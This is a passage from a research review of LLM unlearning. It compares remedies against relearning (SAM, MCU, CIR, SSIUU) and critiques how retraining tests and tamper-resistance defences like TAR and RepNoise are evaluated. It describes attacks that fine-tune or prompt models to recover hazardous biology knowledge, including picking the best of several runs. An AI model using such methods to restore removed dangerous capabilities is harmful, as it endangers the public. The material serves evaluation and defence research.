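The second term penalizes steepness. In practice, each training step first moves the weights by δ, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient to the weights as they were before the move.

Fan and colleagues retrained each unlearned model on 20 to 60 forget examples and averaged the results over five random draws. They also tried other ways of flattening the surface, including random smoothing (averaging F over random changes to the weights) and weight averaging (combining several saved copies of the model). The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives 25%.

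| Method | Before retraining | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| NPO with random smoothing | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| NPO with weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 57% |

SAM helped most, but its lead over plain NPO shrank from 13 points with 20 retraining examples to 8 with 60. Repeating the same 20 examples did not shrink the lead. SAM also reduced recovery when the retraining text was news articles, arithmetic problems or film reviews. It improved RMU and gradient difference too.

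These results show that flattening the surface helps against short retraining, but the theory doesn't fully explain why. Fan and colleagues set ρ, the radius of the neighbourhood that SAM protects, to 0.01. Moving each of seven billion weights by one millionth already adds up to a distance of 0.08, so even a brief fine-tuning run probably leaves that neighbourhood. The plots are also weak evidence about retraining, because they follow two random directions while retraining follows the gradient. A surface can look flat along random directions and still fall steeply along the gradient.

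### Directions that retraining reverses

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* looks for the weakness in the activations. At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for one token are a list of 4,096 numbers. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these lists vary most across the forget set. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. The researchers interpret the dominant directions as features that many texts on a subject share, and the minor ones as details of particular texts.

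They recorded the activations of the original model (h_o), the unlearned model (h_u) and the retrained model (h_r). For each direction v_k, they calculated how much of the change from unlearning the retraining had reversed:

recovery_k = ⟨h_u − h_r, v_k⟩ / ⟨h_u − h_o, v_k⟩

The angle brackets measure how far a change goes along v_k. A value of 1 means complete reversal, and 0 means no reversal. Unlearning had changed mainly the dominant directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change in the minor directions. The pattern held for gradient ascent, NPO and RMU.

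A simplified analysis, which treats the model as linear near its original weights, predicts that

recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T)

where σ_k² is the variance of the activations along v_k, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose retraining has reversed 95% of the change in one direction. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same number of steps would reverse only about 3%.

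The remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the parts of the activations that lie along their mean and strongest components before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss acts mainly on the minor directions. The researchers added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which trains certain layers so that their output on forget text is at right angles to the original output. They also combined MCU with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an earlier method by Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang that removes the common directions from the weight updates.

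They tested all of these with Deeb and Roger's design, retraining on four-fifths of the facts and testing on the rest. The next table shows the average probability, in percent, that each model gave the right option on the held-out questions after retraining.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no retraining | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| NPO | 57.1 | 66.7 | 63.4 |
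| NPO with SAM | 57.7 | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | 28.5 | 31.4 | 36.9 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

(SAM with MLP Breaking alone is missing because the paper prints identical figures for it on two different datasets.)

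SAM barely helped NPO here, although Fan and colleagues found that the combination clearly worked better than NPO alone. The retraining here was much longer, with up to 100 passes over most of the forgotten facts, so a flatter loss surface may delay recovery without preventing it. Singh and colleagues also could not get NPO with SAM to work well on their history questions.

MCU also did little by itself. CIR produced most of the improvement, and adding MCU lowered the figure by a further 3 to 9 points. Both methods steer unlearning away from the dominant directions, so CIR's large effect still supports the general idea.

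The models in the table did not all have the same accuracy after unlearning, so the researchers also compared saved copies that had forgotten about equally. On cybersecurity, retraining raised a copy unlearned with CIR alone from 23.6% to 38.9%, and a copy with MCU added from 23.9% to 32.6%. On biology, where both copies started near 23%, the copy with CIR alone reached 29.6% and the one with MCU added reached 25.4%. MCU's advantage therefore isn't just a result of how much the model had forgotten before retraining.

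Another control varied which directions MCU left out of the loss. Leaving out the dominant directions gave 31.6% on cybersecurity after retraining, while leaving out the same number of random ones gave 37.6%, about the same as CIR without MCU. This is the best evidence that the choice of directions matters. On biology, the figures were 26.4% and 29.7%.

But the test sets were tiny, with about 41 of the 203 cybersecurity questions and 29 of the 144 biology questions. The researchers also chose how many directions to leave out partly based on accuracy after retraining, which tends to make the result look better than it is. The number of directions made little difference on cybersecurity. On biology, leaving out only two raised accuracy after retraining to 36.7%, which is worse than without MCU, while leaving out 4 to 32 gave 24% to 27%. MCU also lowered accuracy after retraining by 5 to 9 points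 on both subjects in two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

The paper concludes that MCU is more effective than SAM, but its full results are mixed. When each was added to CIR, MCU gave the lower figure in four of six comparisons. SAM gave the lower figure in the other two, which were the cybersecurity result in the table and an RMU model on biology (33.0%, against 39.5% for MCU).

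The researchers also retrained the models to reproduce the original model's activations on the retraining facts. This attack directly targets the changes in activations, but it requires the original model, so it is useful as a diagnostic rather than a realistic threat. Gradient ascent failed completely, scoring 58.6% on the held-out cybersecurity questions. CIR rose to 35.8%, and CIR with MCU to 28.7%. Both CIR scores are lower than after ordinary retraining, so this attack wasn't the stronger one on cybersecurity.

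### Neurons that suppress the answer

A model can stop giving an answer in two ways. The neurons that produced it can lose their effect, or other neurons can learn to oppose them. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, tried to measure which of these happens during unlearning. They calculated the influence of each neuron on the right answer as

A = h · ∂P/∂h

where h is the neuron's activation and P is the probability that the model gives to the answer. The result estimates how much the neuron's current activity raises or lowers that probability. If unlearning erases knowledge, positive influences should shrink. If it hides the knowledge, negative influences should grow.

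Yang and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and FaithUn, a set of questions about celebrities whose answers the model had learned in pretraining. For most of the unlearning methods they tried, negative influence grew more than positive influence shrank. The opposing neurons, which they call "spurious unlearning neurons", appeared mainly in the parts of the attention layers that determine how strongly one word draws on another. The suppression may therefore work by cutting the link between a person's name and the fact.

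They also converted the activations in the network's middle layers directly into word probabilities, and compared the probability of the right answer with that of a random wrong one. A model with no information should have given the right answer the higher probability half the time. After gradient difference, some of the later layers did so only about 20% of the time, so the model, like the one that avoids 1948, must still have had information about the right answers.

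The remedy, called SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference. At each step, it discourages changes in the influence of neurons that already oppose the answer, so the model has to forget by weakening the neurons that support the answer. Yang and colleagues then retrained the models on 10% or 30% of the forget set and tested them on the rest. They also retrained the models on 1,000 general instructions unrelated to the celebrities. The figures are the percentage of answers each model got right.

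| Model and method | After 10% of the forget set | After 30% of the forget set | After general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 |
| Llama, NPO | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 |
| Llama, SSIUU | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 27.8 | 42.9 | 23.3 |
| Qwen, NPO | 23.3 | 47.9 | 18.2 |
| Qwen, SSIUU | 4.8 | 29.4 | 13.0 |

SSIUU clearly improved on gradient difference, the method it modifies. It beat NPO by only a few points on Llama but by more on Qwen-2.5, which also has 3 billion parameters. On TOFU, SSIUU lowered the score from 45.4 to 31.8 after retraining on a tenth of the forget set, but made no difference after retraining on the general instructions.

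The absolute scores are hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues tested only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly. FaithUn questions have three options, so a model that knew nothing could score about 33% if retraining reshuffled its guesses, or close to zero if retraining left them unchanged. Gradient difference on Llama scored well above that range, so it had hidden at least some of the knowledge. The scores for SSIUU are within the range, which is consistent with removal but doesn't prove it.

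The influence measure is also less informative when the model gives an answer a very low probability. A small change in any neuron then hardly affects that probability, so all the influences shrink whether or not the knowledge is still there. A fall in positive influence is therefore weak evidence of erasure. The account relies mainly on the growth of negative influence, which is harder to explain by low probability alone.

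### Weights that have barely moved

In image classifiers, researchers can compare an unlearned model with a true reference model. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 pictures in ten classes, and then made it forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. The pictures had to be unusual because the reference model classified typical airplanes correctly anyway.

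After unlearning with several common methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was about 50%, close to the reference model's. When Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the retain set alone, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%, while the reference model's stayed near 50% after the same fine-tuning. The reference model's result rules out leakage from the retain pictures, so the information must still have been in the unlearned models' weights.

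Methods that moved the weights further from those of the original model generally resisted retraining better, and the methods that failed most badly had left the weights close to the original. Siddiqui and colleagues also blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions and measured the accuracy of each blend. For methods that failed, accuracy stayed high in every blend, whereas it collapsed partway between the original and the reference model.

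They used this finding to design three methods. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model on retain data. The second adds a training term that rewards distance from the original weights. The third creates a barrier by making the halfway blend perform badly. Noise and the distance term both worked much better than existing methods. The barrier lowered the accuracy of the blends but helped less, because the weights hadn't moved far. Distance therefore predicted resistance to retraining better than the barrier did.

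None of the remedies fully matched the reference model. After 100 passes of repair, Weight Distortion left accuracy on the forgotten pictures at 45.8%, and fine-tuning on retain data raised it to 58.6%. On a set of larger pictures, the model with the distance term reached 73.9% after the same kind of retraining, compared with 63.5% for the reference model and 93.4% for SCRUB, an existing method. The distance term also did not work on a network with twice as many parameters. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute this to settings carried over from the smaller network.

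The distance the weights move can't fully explain whether knowledge returns, because swapping two neurons along with all their connections moves the weights a long way without changing what the network computes. Adding random noise and then repairing the network on retain data is less likely to leave the computation unchanged, since the noise breaks what the network has learned and the repair rebuilds only part of it. UNDO depends on the same principle.

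### Networks whose knowledge can be read

Nobody can tell whether a fact is stored in a large language model by looking at its weights. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks small enough to make this possible. Each network has two layers and takes a list of true-or-false inputs. It must output yes if every input in at least one of several groups is true. Each group, such as inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15, counts as one piece of knowledge.

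After training, the first layer shows which groups the network has learned. Some neurons have large positive weights on one group's inputs and push the output toward yes. Others push the output toward no and cancel false alarms.

Kodama and colleagues used three methods to make these networks forget one group. The first was gradient ascent. The second was a form of distillation, in which they trained a fresh student network to copy the original on data without that group. For the third, they computed a task vector by fine-tuning the original on the group and recording how the weights changed, then subtracted that change from the original weights. They tuned each method so that the network no longer recognized the target group but still recognized the others.

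The table shows how many retraining steps the network needed to recognize the target group 80% of the time again. Each number is the median of the runs that reached 80% within 60 steps. The weight change is a cosine distance, which is 0 if the weights point in the same direction as before and 1 if they are at right angles to it. The table lists the change for the "yes" neurons first and the "no" neurons second.

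| Method | Weight change | Retrained on the target group | Retrained on other groups only | Retrained on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 and 0.002 | 7 | 37 (54% of runs never recovered) | 9 |
| Task vector | 0.004 and 0.017 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) | 10 |
| Distillation | 1.013 and 0.989 | 17 | No run recovered | No run recovered |

Only distillation removed the stored group. Gradient ascent and the task vector left it almost intact, and retraining on examples of entirely different groups could bring it back. Recovery was faster when the groups shared some inputs, taking a median of 25 steps after gradient ascent and 6 after the task vector.

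The large weight change doesn't prove removal by itself, because the student started from random weights and would look different even if it had learned the target group again. Its failure to recover the target group when retrained on other groups is better evidence. Its failure to recover when retrained on all groups together is harder to interpret, because that data included the target. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the student had organized its neurons around the other groups and couldn't easily fit in another one.

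They also asked whether retraining reverses the weight changes made by unlearning or restores the knowledge by changing the weights at random. They measured what share of the weight change during retraining lay along the same line as the change during unlearning. For the weights on the target group, the average was between 0.97 and 1.00 after unlearning with a task vector and between 0.85 and 1.00 after gradient ascent. A random change would average roughly 0.3 to 0.4 in groups of four to eight inputs. The measure doesn't distinguish moving back from moving further away, but the weights had almost certainly moved back, since the networks recognized the group again.

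### Where the explanations agree and conflict

All four explanations describe a change that is easy to undo, and two of them have a mathematical connection. Near a solution, the share of the change from unlearning that survives T steps of retraining in a given direction is roughly

(1 − ηλ)^T

where η is the size of the retraining steps and λ is now the curvature of the retraining loss in that direction. If ηλ is 0.1, less than 1% of the change remains after 50 steps. If it is 0.001, about 95% remains. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* uses this formula to explain CIR, on the assumption that the directions CIR removes are also the steep ones. SAM flattens the surface around the unlearned model, while CIR and MCU try to make the changes where the surface is already flat. This may be why SAM sometimes adds to the effect of CIR.

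The presence of neurons that suppress knowledge also fits the finding that weights barely change, because counteracting knowledge takes a smaller change than removing it from many layers. In the two-layer networks, the "no" neurons changed slightly more than the "yes" neurons, as one would expect from suppression, although both changed very little.

The explanations conflict over whether robustness depends more on how far unlearning moves the weights or on the direction it moves them. Any large move should help if distance is decisive, while a small move in the right direction should be enough if direction is. Measuring how far CIR and MCU move the weights would help settle this, because a robust model that stayed close to the original would show that a large move isn't necessary.

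The two explanations also predict different results for retraining on unrelated text. If knowledge returns because the unlearned weights are too close to the original ones, almost any fine-tuning might restore it. If retraining has to reverse particular dominant directions, only text that uses those directions should work. Dang and colleagues' results favour the second prediction, since computer security documents restored biology knowledge but Wikipedia articles did not. The image classifier results also favour it, because new pictures from the same ten classes restored less than the retain pictures the network had already trained on, even though the two sets were closely matched.

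Of the four remedies, the combination of CIR and MCU has the strongest held-out result on language models, because it had to withstand retraining on most of the forget set. SSIUU improved held-out results under lighter retraining, and SAM's benefit depended heavily on the base method. Siddiqui and colleagues tested their remedies only on image classifiers. The closest equivalent for language models, UNDO, had mixed results on Gemma.

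## Studies that test the test

A retraining test can mislead in two ways. The retraining may teach the tested facts to a model that had lost them, making it appear that the model had kept them all along. Facts that are still in the weights may also go undetected because the retraining fails to bring them back. To find out how well the test works, researchers have to run it on models that they already know either contain or lack the facts.

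### Models with nothing to remember

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the retraining test on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model released before the TOFU benchmark existed. Its training data therefore couldn't have included TOFU's 200 invented authors. The researchers made 2,000 multiple-choice questions about these authors, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. A tester who saw the same result in an unlearned model would have concluded that it still retained the authors' biographies.

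Feng and colleagues blame spurious correlations in TOFU but don't identify them. One is probably between names and birthplaces. For example, a fictitious author in TOFU who was born in Kuwait City is called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, so a model that learns this pattern can rule out some wrong options. Phi-1.5 may also simply have improved at answering multiple-choice questions. Feng and colleagues describe each item as being about a different person, but the set has ten questions per author, so splitting it by question would put the same author on both sides of the split.

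The false alarms were larger in image classifiers. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports results for classifiers trained without one class of pictures, repeated for each of ten classes. At first, none of these models classified any pictures of its missing class correctly. After an existing relearning test called PRA, they classified between 39% and 86% correctly, with an average of 70%. Models trained on all ten classes averaged 85%, so PRA can appear to recover most of the knowledge of a class from models that never had it. The paper's own test, SFRA, produced smaller false alarms, averaging 23% but reaching 54% for one class.

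But teaching poorly explains some of the results on language models. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which retraining on five samples from the retain set raised an RMU model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five samples might teach a model the answer format, but they could not teach it that many answers.

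### The never-taught control

A tester can measure how much the retraining itself teaches by giving the same retraining to a model that never learned the facts. Deeb and Roger did this with invented birthdays, and that model got at most 31.2% right, compared with 25% for guessing.

Even this small gain may be luck. Random guessing on 157 questions gives a score between about 18% and 32% in 95% of attempts. Deeb and Roger usually try six learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights) and record accuracy after each of six passes. If they searched as widely here, 31.2% was the best of 36 scores, and a best score that high would be unsurprising from random guessing.

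With such a control, the tester can separate the two effects:

share recovered = (A_unlearned − A_control) / (A_original − A_control)

where each A is accuracy on the held-out facts after the same retraining. Suppose the control scores 40%, the unlearned model 60% and the original 80%, and guessing gives 25%. The retraining taught the control 15 points' worth, through leakage, shortcuts or practice with the format. Only the other 20 points of the unlearned model's score count as recovery, so the share is 20/40, or 50%. The plain recovery rate would be 75%. The subtraction is approximate, since retraining can't teach a fact that the model has already recovered, but it removes the error that Phi-1.5 exposed.

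For TOFU, this control takes almost no extra work, because it can use the model from before it learned the biographies. It is harder for facts learned in pretraining, where it could use a model trained on filtered data, like those O'Brien and colleagues built, or one trained before the facts existed. Deeb and Roger had no such control for their three datasets of pretraining facts. For WMDP, they relied on a similarity filter and checked by hand that the closest remaining pairs of questions weren't about the same facts. Leakage would have to be very large to explain recovery rates above 88%, but measuring it would require a control.

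A reference model provides more information than a never-taught control because it also shows how a model without the forget set behaves before any retraining. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that testers should also compare the unlearned model's activations with the reference model's and check whether the differences are random or structured. A structured difference may be a trace of the forgotten data even when the two models give the same answers.

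### Answers by letter and by text

A multiple-choice question can be scored in at least two reasonable ways. The tester can show the model all four options and see which letter it assigns the highest probability, or leave the options out, compute the average log probability per token of each answer's text, and pick the answer with the highest average. Feng and colleagues scored the same retrained models both ways on the WMDP biology questions. Accuracy tended to return to the original model's level when scored by letter, but it did not when scored by text, particularly for models unlearned with NPO.

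The lower text score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. NPO makes the forget text improbable, so text scoring partly measures whether that suppression has worn off. Under letter scoring, the model needs only a slight preference for the right option. If a control model that was never taught the information stays near chance, a high letter score is good evidence that the information is in the weights, even if a low text score suggests that the model can't readily write it out.

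Letter scoring sometimes gives a lower score than reading the model's full reply. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested a Llama 3 model protected by tamper-resistant training (TAR), a method meant to stop fine-tuning from restoring biological knowledge. The first released version scored about 25% with letter scoring in the benchmark's standard format. Without any retraining, it scored above 45% when they asked the same questions in Llama's chat format and had either GPT-4o or a person read the answer from its full reply. TAR's developers later found that biology text had contaminated the retain set, and the corrected version didn't have this weakness.

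The format of the retraining data also affects recovery. Feng and colleagues took one model that had unlearned biology from multiple-choice questions and another that had unlearned it from documents, then retrained each on both kinds of text. Recovery tended to take fewer samples when the retraining format matched the unlearning format. A tester who doesn't know how the developer did the unlearning could pick the wrong format and underestimate how easily the knowledge returns.

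Feng and colleagues propose a leakage matrix, a table of how much forgotten information a model reveals in each answer format. Their results show why testing one format isn't enough. They searched for short strings of text that would draw the right answer from a model. The unlearning methods RMU and NPO both made the answer slightly harder to draw out than it was with the original model when the model only had to pick a letter. When it had to write out the answer, RMU still made this harder, but NPO tended to make it easier.

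### How much information the test puts in

Feng and colleagues also propose an injection budget, a limit on how much information the test itself may supply. The idea came from attacks that use prompts. One attack put an optimized string of 100 tokens in front of every question and raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on almost 1,300 biology questions. Feng and colleagues calculate that 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits and that the correct answers take about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle have contained all the answers.

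That calculation shows only what would fit in the string. It also overstates how much information the string would need, because guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right. The mutual information at 55% accuracy is closer to 380 bits. But the attackers optimized the string on fewer than ten questions, whose answers total less than 20 bits.

Feng and colleagues also tested the idea by making a copy of a small Llama model memorize the benchmark and optimizing a string on this copy, using seven questions. Putting the string in front of the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried answers over from the copy, or it may just have made the model better at multiple choice. Repeating the procedure on a copy that hadn't memorized the answers would help to separate these explanations.

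Counting the bits in retraining data can mislead. Deeb and Roger's 628 retraining facts carry up to 1,256 bits of answers, but these should not help with the test facts if the facts really are independent. A budget should limit the information about the test facts, and a never-taught control measures the effect of that information directly. Feng and colleagues call their own measures heuristic. A budget is most useful where no control exists, as with many facts from pretraining.

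### Equal effort and the form of the sentence

Weak or uneven retraining produces the opposite error. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, compared retraining texts more and less related to the forgotten subject and found that closely related text brought back the most knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) noted that the texts also differed in length. *BLUR* measured recovery after one pass over each text, so the model got more updates from the longer ones. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement could miss the peak.

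Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same number of steps for every text and reported the result from the best step. Most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum" filler, which contains no information about Harry Potter, did about as well as passages about him. However, both studies scored answers by how many words they shared with the original model's answers, so a model will score higher if it just starts writing normal sentences again.

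Their experiment on TOFU uses a stricter score. They made a model forget ten authors, then asked for each author's full name and accepted only an exact match. One retraining set had other questions about the same ten authors. The other asked for full names in the same form as the test, but only of authors the model was supposed to remember. When the model had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on questions about the forgotten authors restored none of their names, even though that set could contain them, while retraining on questions about the other authors restored the missing names within a few updates.

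Yoon and colleagues attribute this to which words unlearning had suppressed. Unlearning raised the loss more on stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" than on the names themselves. Retraining on sentences of the same form restored the phrases, which also brought back the names. A tester who retrained only on text about the same subject would have overestimated how well unlearning had worked.

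They propose paraphrasing the forget questions in many ways before unlearning. The names then stayed suppressed when they retrained on the full-name questions about other authors. But paraphrasing also lowered the similarity between the retraining questions and the forgotten ones from 0.45 to 0.22, where 1 means identical text. The questions about the same authors had already failed to restore the names at a similarity of 0.23, so the names may have been gone or the test may have become weaker. Retraining on equally varied questions about other authors would be a fairer check.

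### Facts hidden one by one

Retraining on some facts recovers others only if the model hides them in a similar way. Deeb and Roger built a model to find out what happens when it doesn't. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on invented birthdays, keeping the second half of its layers fixed, until it got 98% of the birthdays right. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. The first half, where the birthdays were stored, was unchanged, so any birthdays the model seemed to forget had to be hidden rather than removed.

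The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so the model couldn't just stop answering questions about birth years. It had to treat the forgotten people differently from the rest, which was difficult and took many attempts. The best version got 35% of the forgotten birthdays right and 82% of the retained ones. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%, about the same as on the retained ones.

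This checks that the test finds knowledge known to be there, and so complements the never-taught control, which checks for false positives. The artificial model is still a fairly easy case, because all the hiding was in the same half of the network. Deeb and Roger also don't know how well their result applies to hiding that arises naturally.

### Defences that slow fine-tuning

A method can also do well on these tests by making the retraining fail. Researchers have checked two such methods from 2024 unusually thoroughly. Representation noising (RepNoise) pushes a model's activations for harmful text toward random noise at every layer. Its developers, Rosati and colleagues, reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples.

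Deeb and Roger retrained a RepNoise model provided by its developers, searching more widely over learning rates and numbers of passes than they did for other methods. Accuracy on the held-out facts rose as high as when they retrained the original model. Qi and colleagues reran the developers' evaluation, changing only the order of the fine-tuning examples. The original code always used the same order, and they shuffled the examples with five random seeds. At two of the learning rates, the worst of the five runs produced a model about as harmful as the same model without RepNoise.

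TAR first disrupts the activations for hazardous text, much as RMU does. It then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes TAR as the first method to hold up under rigorous red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break it). According to Qi and colleagues, the claim covered up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and 28 kinds of attack, although TAR's developers had reported that one common form of fine-tuning largely defeated TAR.

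Qi and colleagues repeated three of the published attacks on the corrected TAR model, five times each. In the original evaluation, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. Those figures were within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the accuracy before TAR. Anyone trying to restore the knowledge can keep the best of several attempts. If one run in three succeeds, five runs have an 87% chance of producing at least one success.

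They also looked at why TAR sometimes withstood retraining. In those runs, the gradients were enormous in the first few steps and the loss shot up, which they suspect broke the model. When training stayed stable, the loss fell smoothly and the biology score returned. The retraining is unlikely to have taught the model everything it recovered, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted much longer retraining on biology, though the models and texts differed. TAR had mostly made fine-tuning unreliable and left the knowledge in place.

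*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) is a newer check. It searched 40 combinations of settings for every pairing of a model with an attack, and counted an attack only if the model's score on a general exam fell by no more than 10%. Without that limit, some models looked dangerous after losing most of their ability. It scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether a model complies with harmful requests and how useful its answers are. This tests refusals rather than removed knowledge, and even TAR's developers claimed only a marginal benefit for refusals, so it isn't a replication of the biology result.

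The released TAR model's worst score after an attack was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's. But its exam score before any attack was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, the average score after malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and didn't improve on the others.

Another defence, Booster, looked effective against a weak attack but not against a strong one. Hossain and colleagues tuned it against an attack of at most 64 steps, with 2% harmful data, and on one model it lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Every version of the defences they tuned this way scored at least 0.82 against full-strength fine-tuning. They also cite a review which found that papers often claim resistance to thousands of steps, while the best result from outside testers is several hundred.

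Tran and Woo run the same risk by making slow relearning the goal of unlearning. They support their delay measure by showing that it agrees with the accuracy a model reaches during relearning. But both measure how hard the model is to retrain, and RepNoise and TAR made retraining harder without removing much knowledge.

### What to report

Researchers can avoid most of these errors, or at least make them visible, by reporting enough about the retraining. Qi and colleagues compare durability claims to the rating of a safe, which may certify that it withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A retraining result should likewise specify what retraining the model was tested against. The following protocol combines the checks above.

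| What to report | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Examples: how many, from where, and in what format and sentence form | Comparing attempts of unequal strength, or missing knowledge because the examples don't resemble the forgotten text |
| Steps: the same limit for every model, with results throughout and the best one marked | Stopping too early, or mistaking overfitting for forgetting |
| Learning rates: a separate search for each model, with the range tried | Taking slow or unstable fine-tuning for removal |
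| Seeds: several runs, with the average, the range and the best | Presenting one failed recovery attempt as a successful defence |
| Held-out split: independent facts with duplicates removed, split at random and also by subject | Counting memorized or leaked answers as recovery, or missing facts that the model hides subject by subject |
| Never-taught control: the same retraining and search on a model that never had the facts | Counting what the test taught as recovery |
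| Reference model: results before and after retraining, where one exists | Treating a model as suspect for relearning as fast as one that never had the data |
| Retain loss: before unlearning, after it and after retraining, on several kinds of text | Mistaking a damaged model for one that has forgotten |
| Answer formats: by letter, by text and in free replies | Drawing a conclusion that holds for only one way of asking |

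Deeb and Roger also search for the learning rate that gives the highest accuracy on the same facts they report, which adds to the bias from reporting the best reading. A cleaner design would choose the settings on one held-out group of facts and report accuracy on another. If there are too few facts to split, running the same search on the never-taught control gives the control a similar advantage, so most of the bias cancels when its accuracy is subtracted.

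All this takes computing time. Six learning rates on two splits make 12 runs for each unlearned model, or 60 with five seeds. The original model and the control need another 60 runs each, but a study of several unlearning methods can reuse those runs for every method.

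## What stronger unlearning costs in retained ability

A developer can lower the forget score further with any method by accepting enough damage to the rest of the model. Invented method C, which added random noise to all the weights, is the extreme case. A retraining result therefore means little unless we also know how much retained ability the model lost, which depends on how strongly the developer applied the method.

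### Curves and budgets

Most unlearning methods have a setting that controls their strength, such as the weight λ on the retain loss in gradient difference. To map the trade-off, a researcher runs the method at several strengths and plots each model's forget accuracy against its retain accuracy. Retraining each model on forget examples gives a second curve, and the gap between the curves shows how much of the forgetting was temporary. A fair comparison of two methods holds them to the same retain budget, the largest loss of retain performance allowed.

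The numbers in the next table are invented. The original model gets 70% of the forget questions right, and guessing would give 25%.

| Fall in retain accuracy | D, before retraining | D, after | E, before retraining | E, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 58% | 68% | 52% | 56% |
| 2 points | 34% | 62% | 40% | 51% |
| 5 points | 26% | 44% | 36% | 49% |

Suppose one paper reports method D at its strongest setting and another reports method E at its weakest. After retraining, D scores 44% on the forgotten material and E scores 56%, which makes D look more robust, but D also lost ten times as much retain accuracy. If both methods may lose at most 0.5 or 2 points of retain accuracy, E scores more than 10 points lower than D. D scores lower only when the limit is 5 points.

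Researchers set very different limits on how much retained ability unlearning may remove. Deeb and Roger let retain accuracy fall by up to 5% of its original value. Sondej and Yang, the developers of CIR, have used a different limit in each of three papers on their own methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let the retain loss rise by up to 0.05 nats. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) stopped unlearning once the loss on Wikipedia text passed 100.1% of its starting value, a rise of only 0.0025 nats for a model with a starting loss of 2.5 nats.

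*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) instead limited the KL divergence between the original and the unlearned model's predictions on Wikipedia text to 0.01. The paper found that this divergence is less noisy than the loss and rises almost steadily during unlearning. However, it also counts harmless changes in the predictions.

Plotting a full curve takes a lot of compute because each point needs its own unlearning run and its own retraining. RepSelect saves some of this work by computing the full weight change once and applying it at several strengths.

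### More strength did not remove the dates

Deeb and Roger measured this tradeoff for RMU on the Years dataset of 20th-century events. They varied the weight on RMU's retain loss from 1,000 down to 0, where a smaller weight means stronger unlearning. At first, forget accuracy fell while retain accuracy held up fairly well. At the strongest settings, retain accuracy dropped to 25%, no better than guessing. Even then, the model had high accuracy on the held-out dates after retraining on other dates.

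They also repeated their main comparison with budgets of 10%, 30% and 100% (no limit). Retraining often restored the forgotten facts even when the unlearning had no retain term. In the full sweep, stronger unlearning destroyed the model's general usefulness before it removed the dates. The sweep covers only one method and one dataset, so it doesn't show that stronger unlearning never helps.

Sondej and Yang's explanation is that ordinary unlearning mostly damages general features, which the model also uses for other text. For example, a model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because it has lost the fact, but also because it no longer understands the word "capital" or expects a name after "is". Most of what the model computes while reading that sentence is general in this way. Retraining on any text that uses the same general features repairs them,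 and the model recovers the fact as a result.

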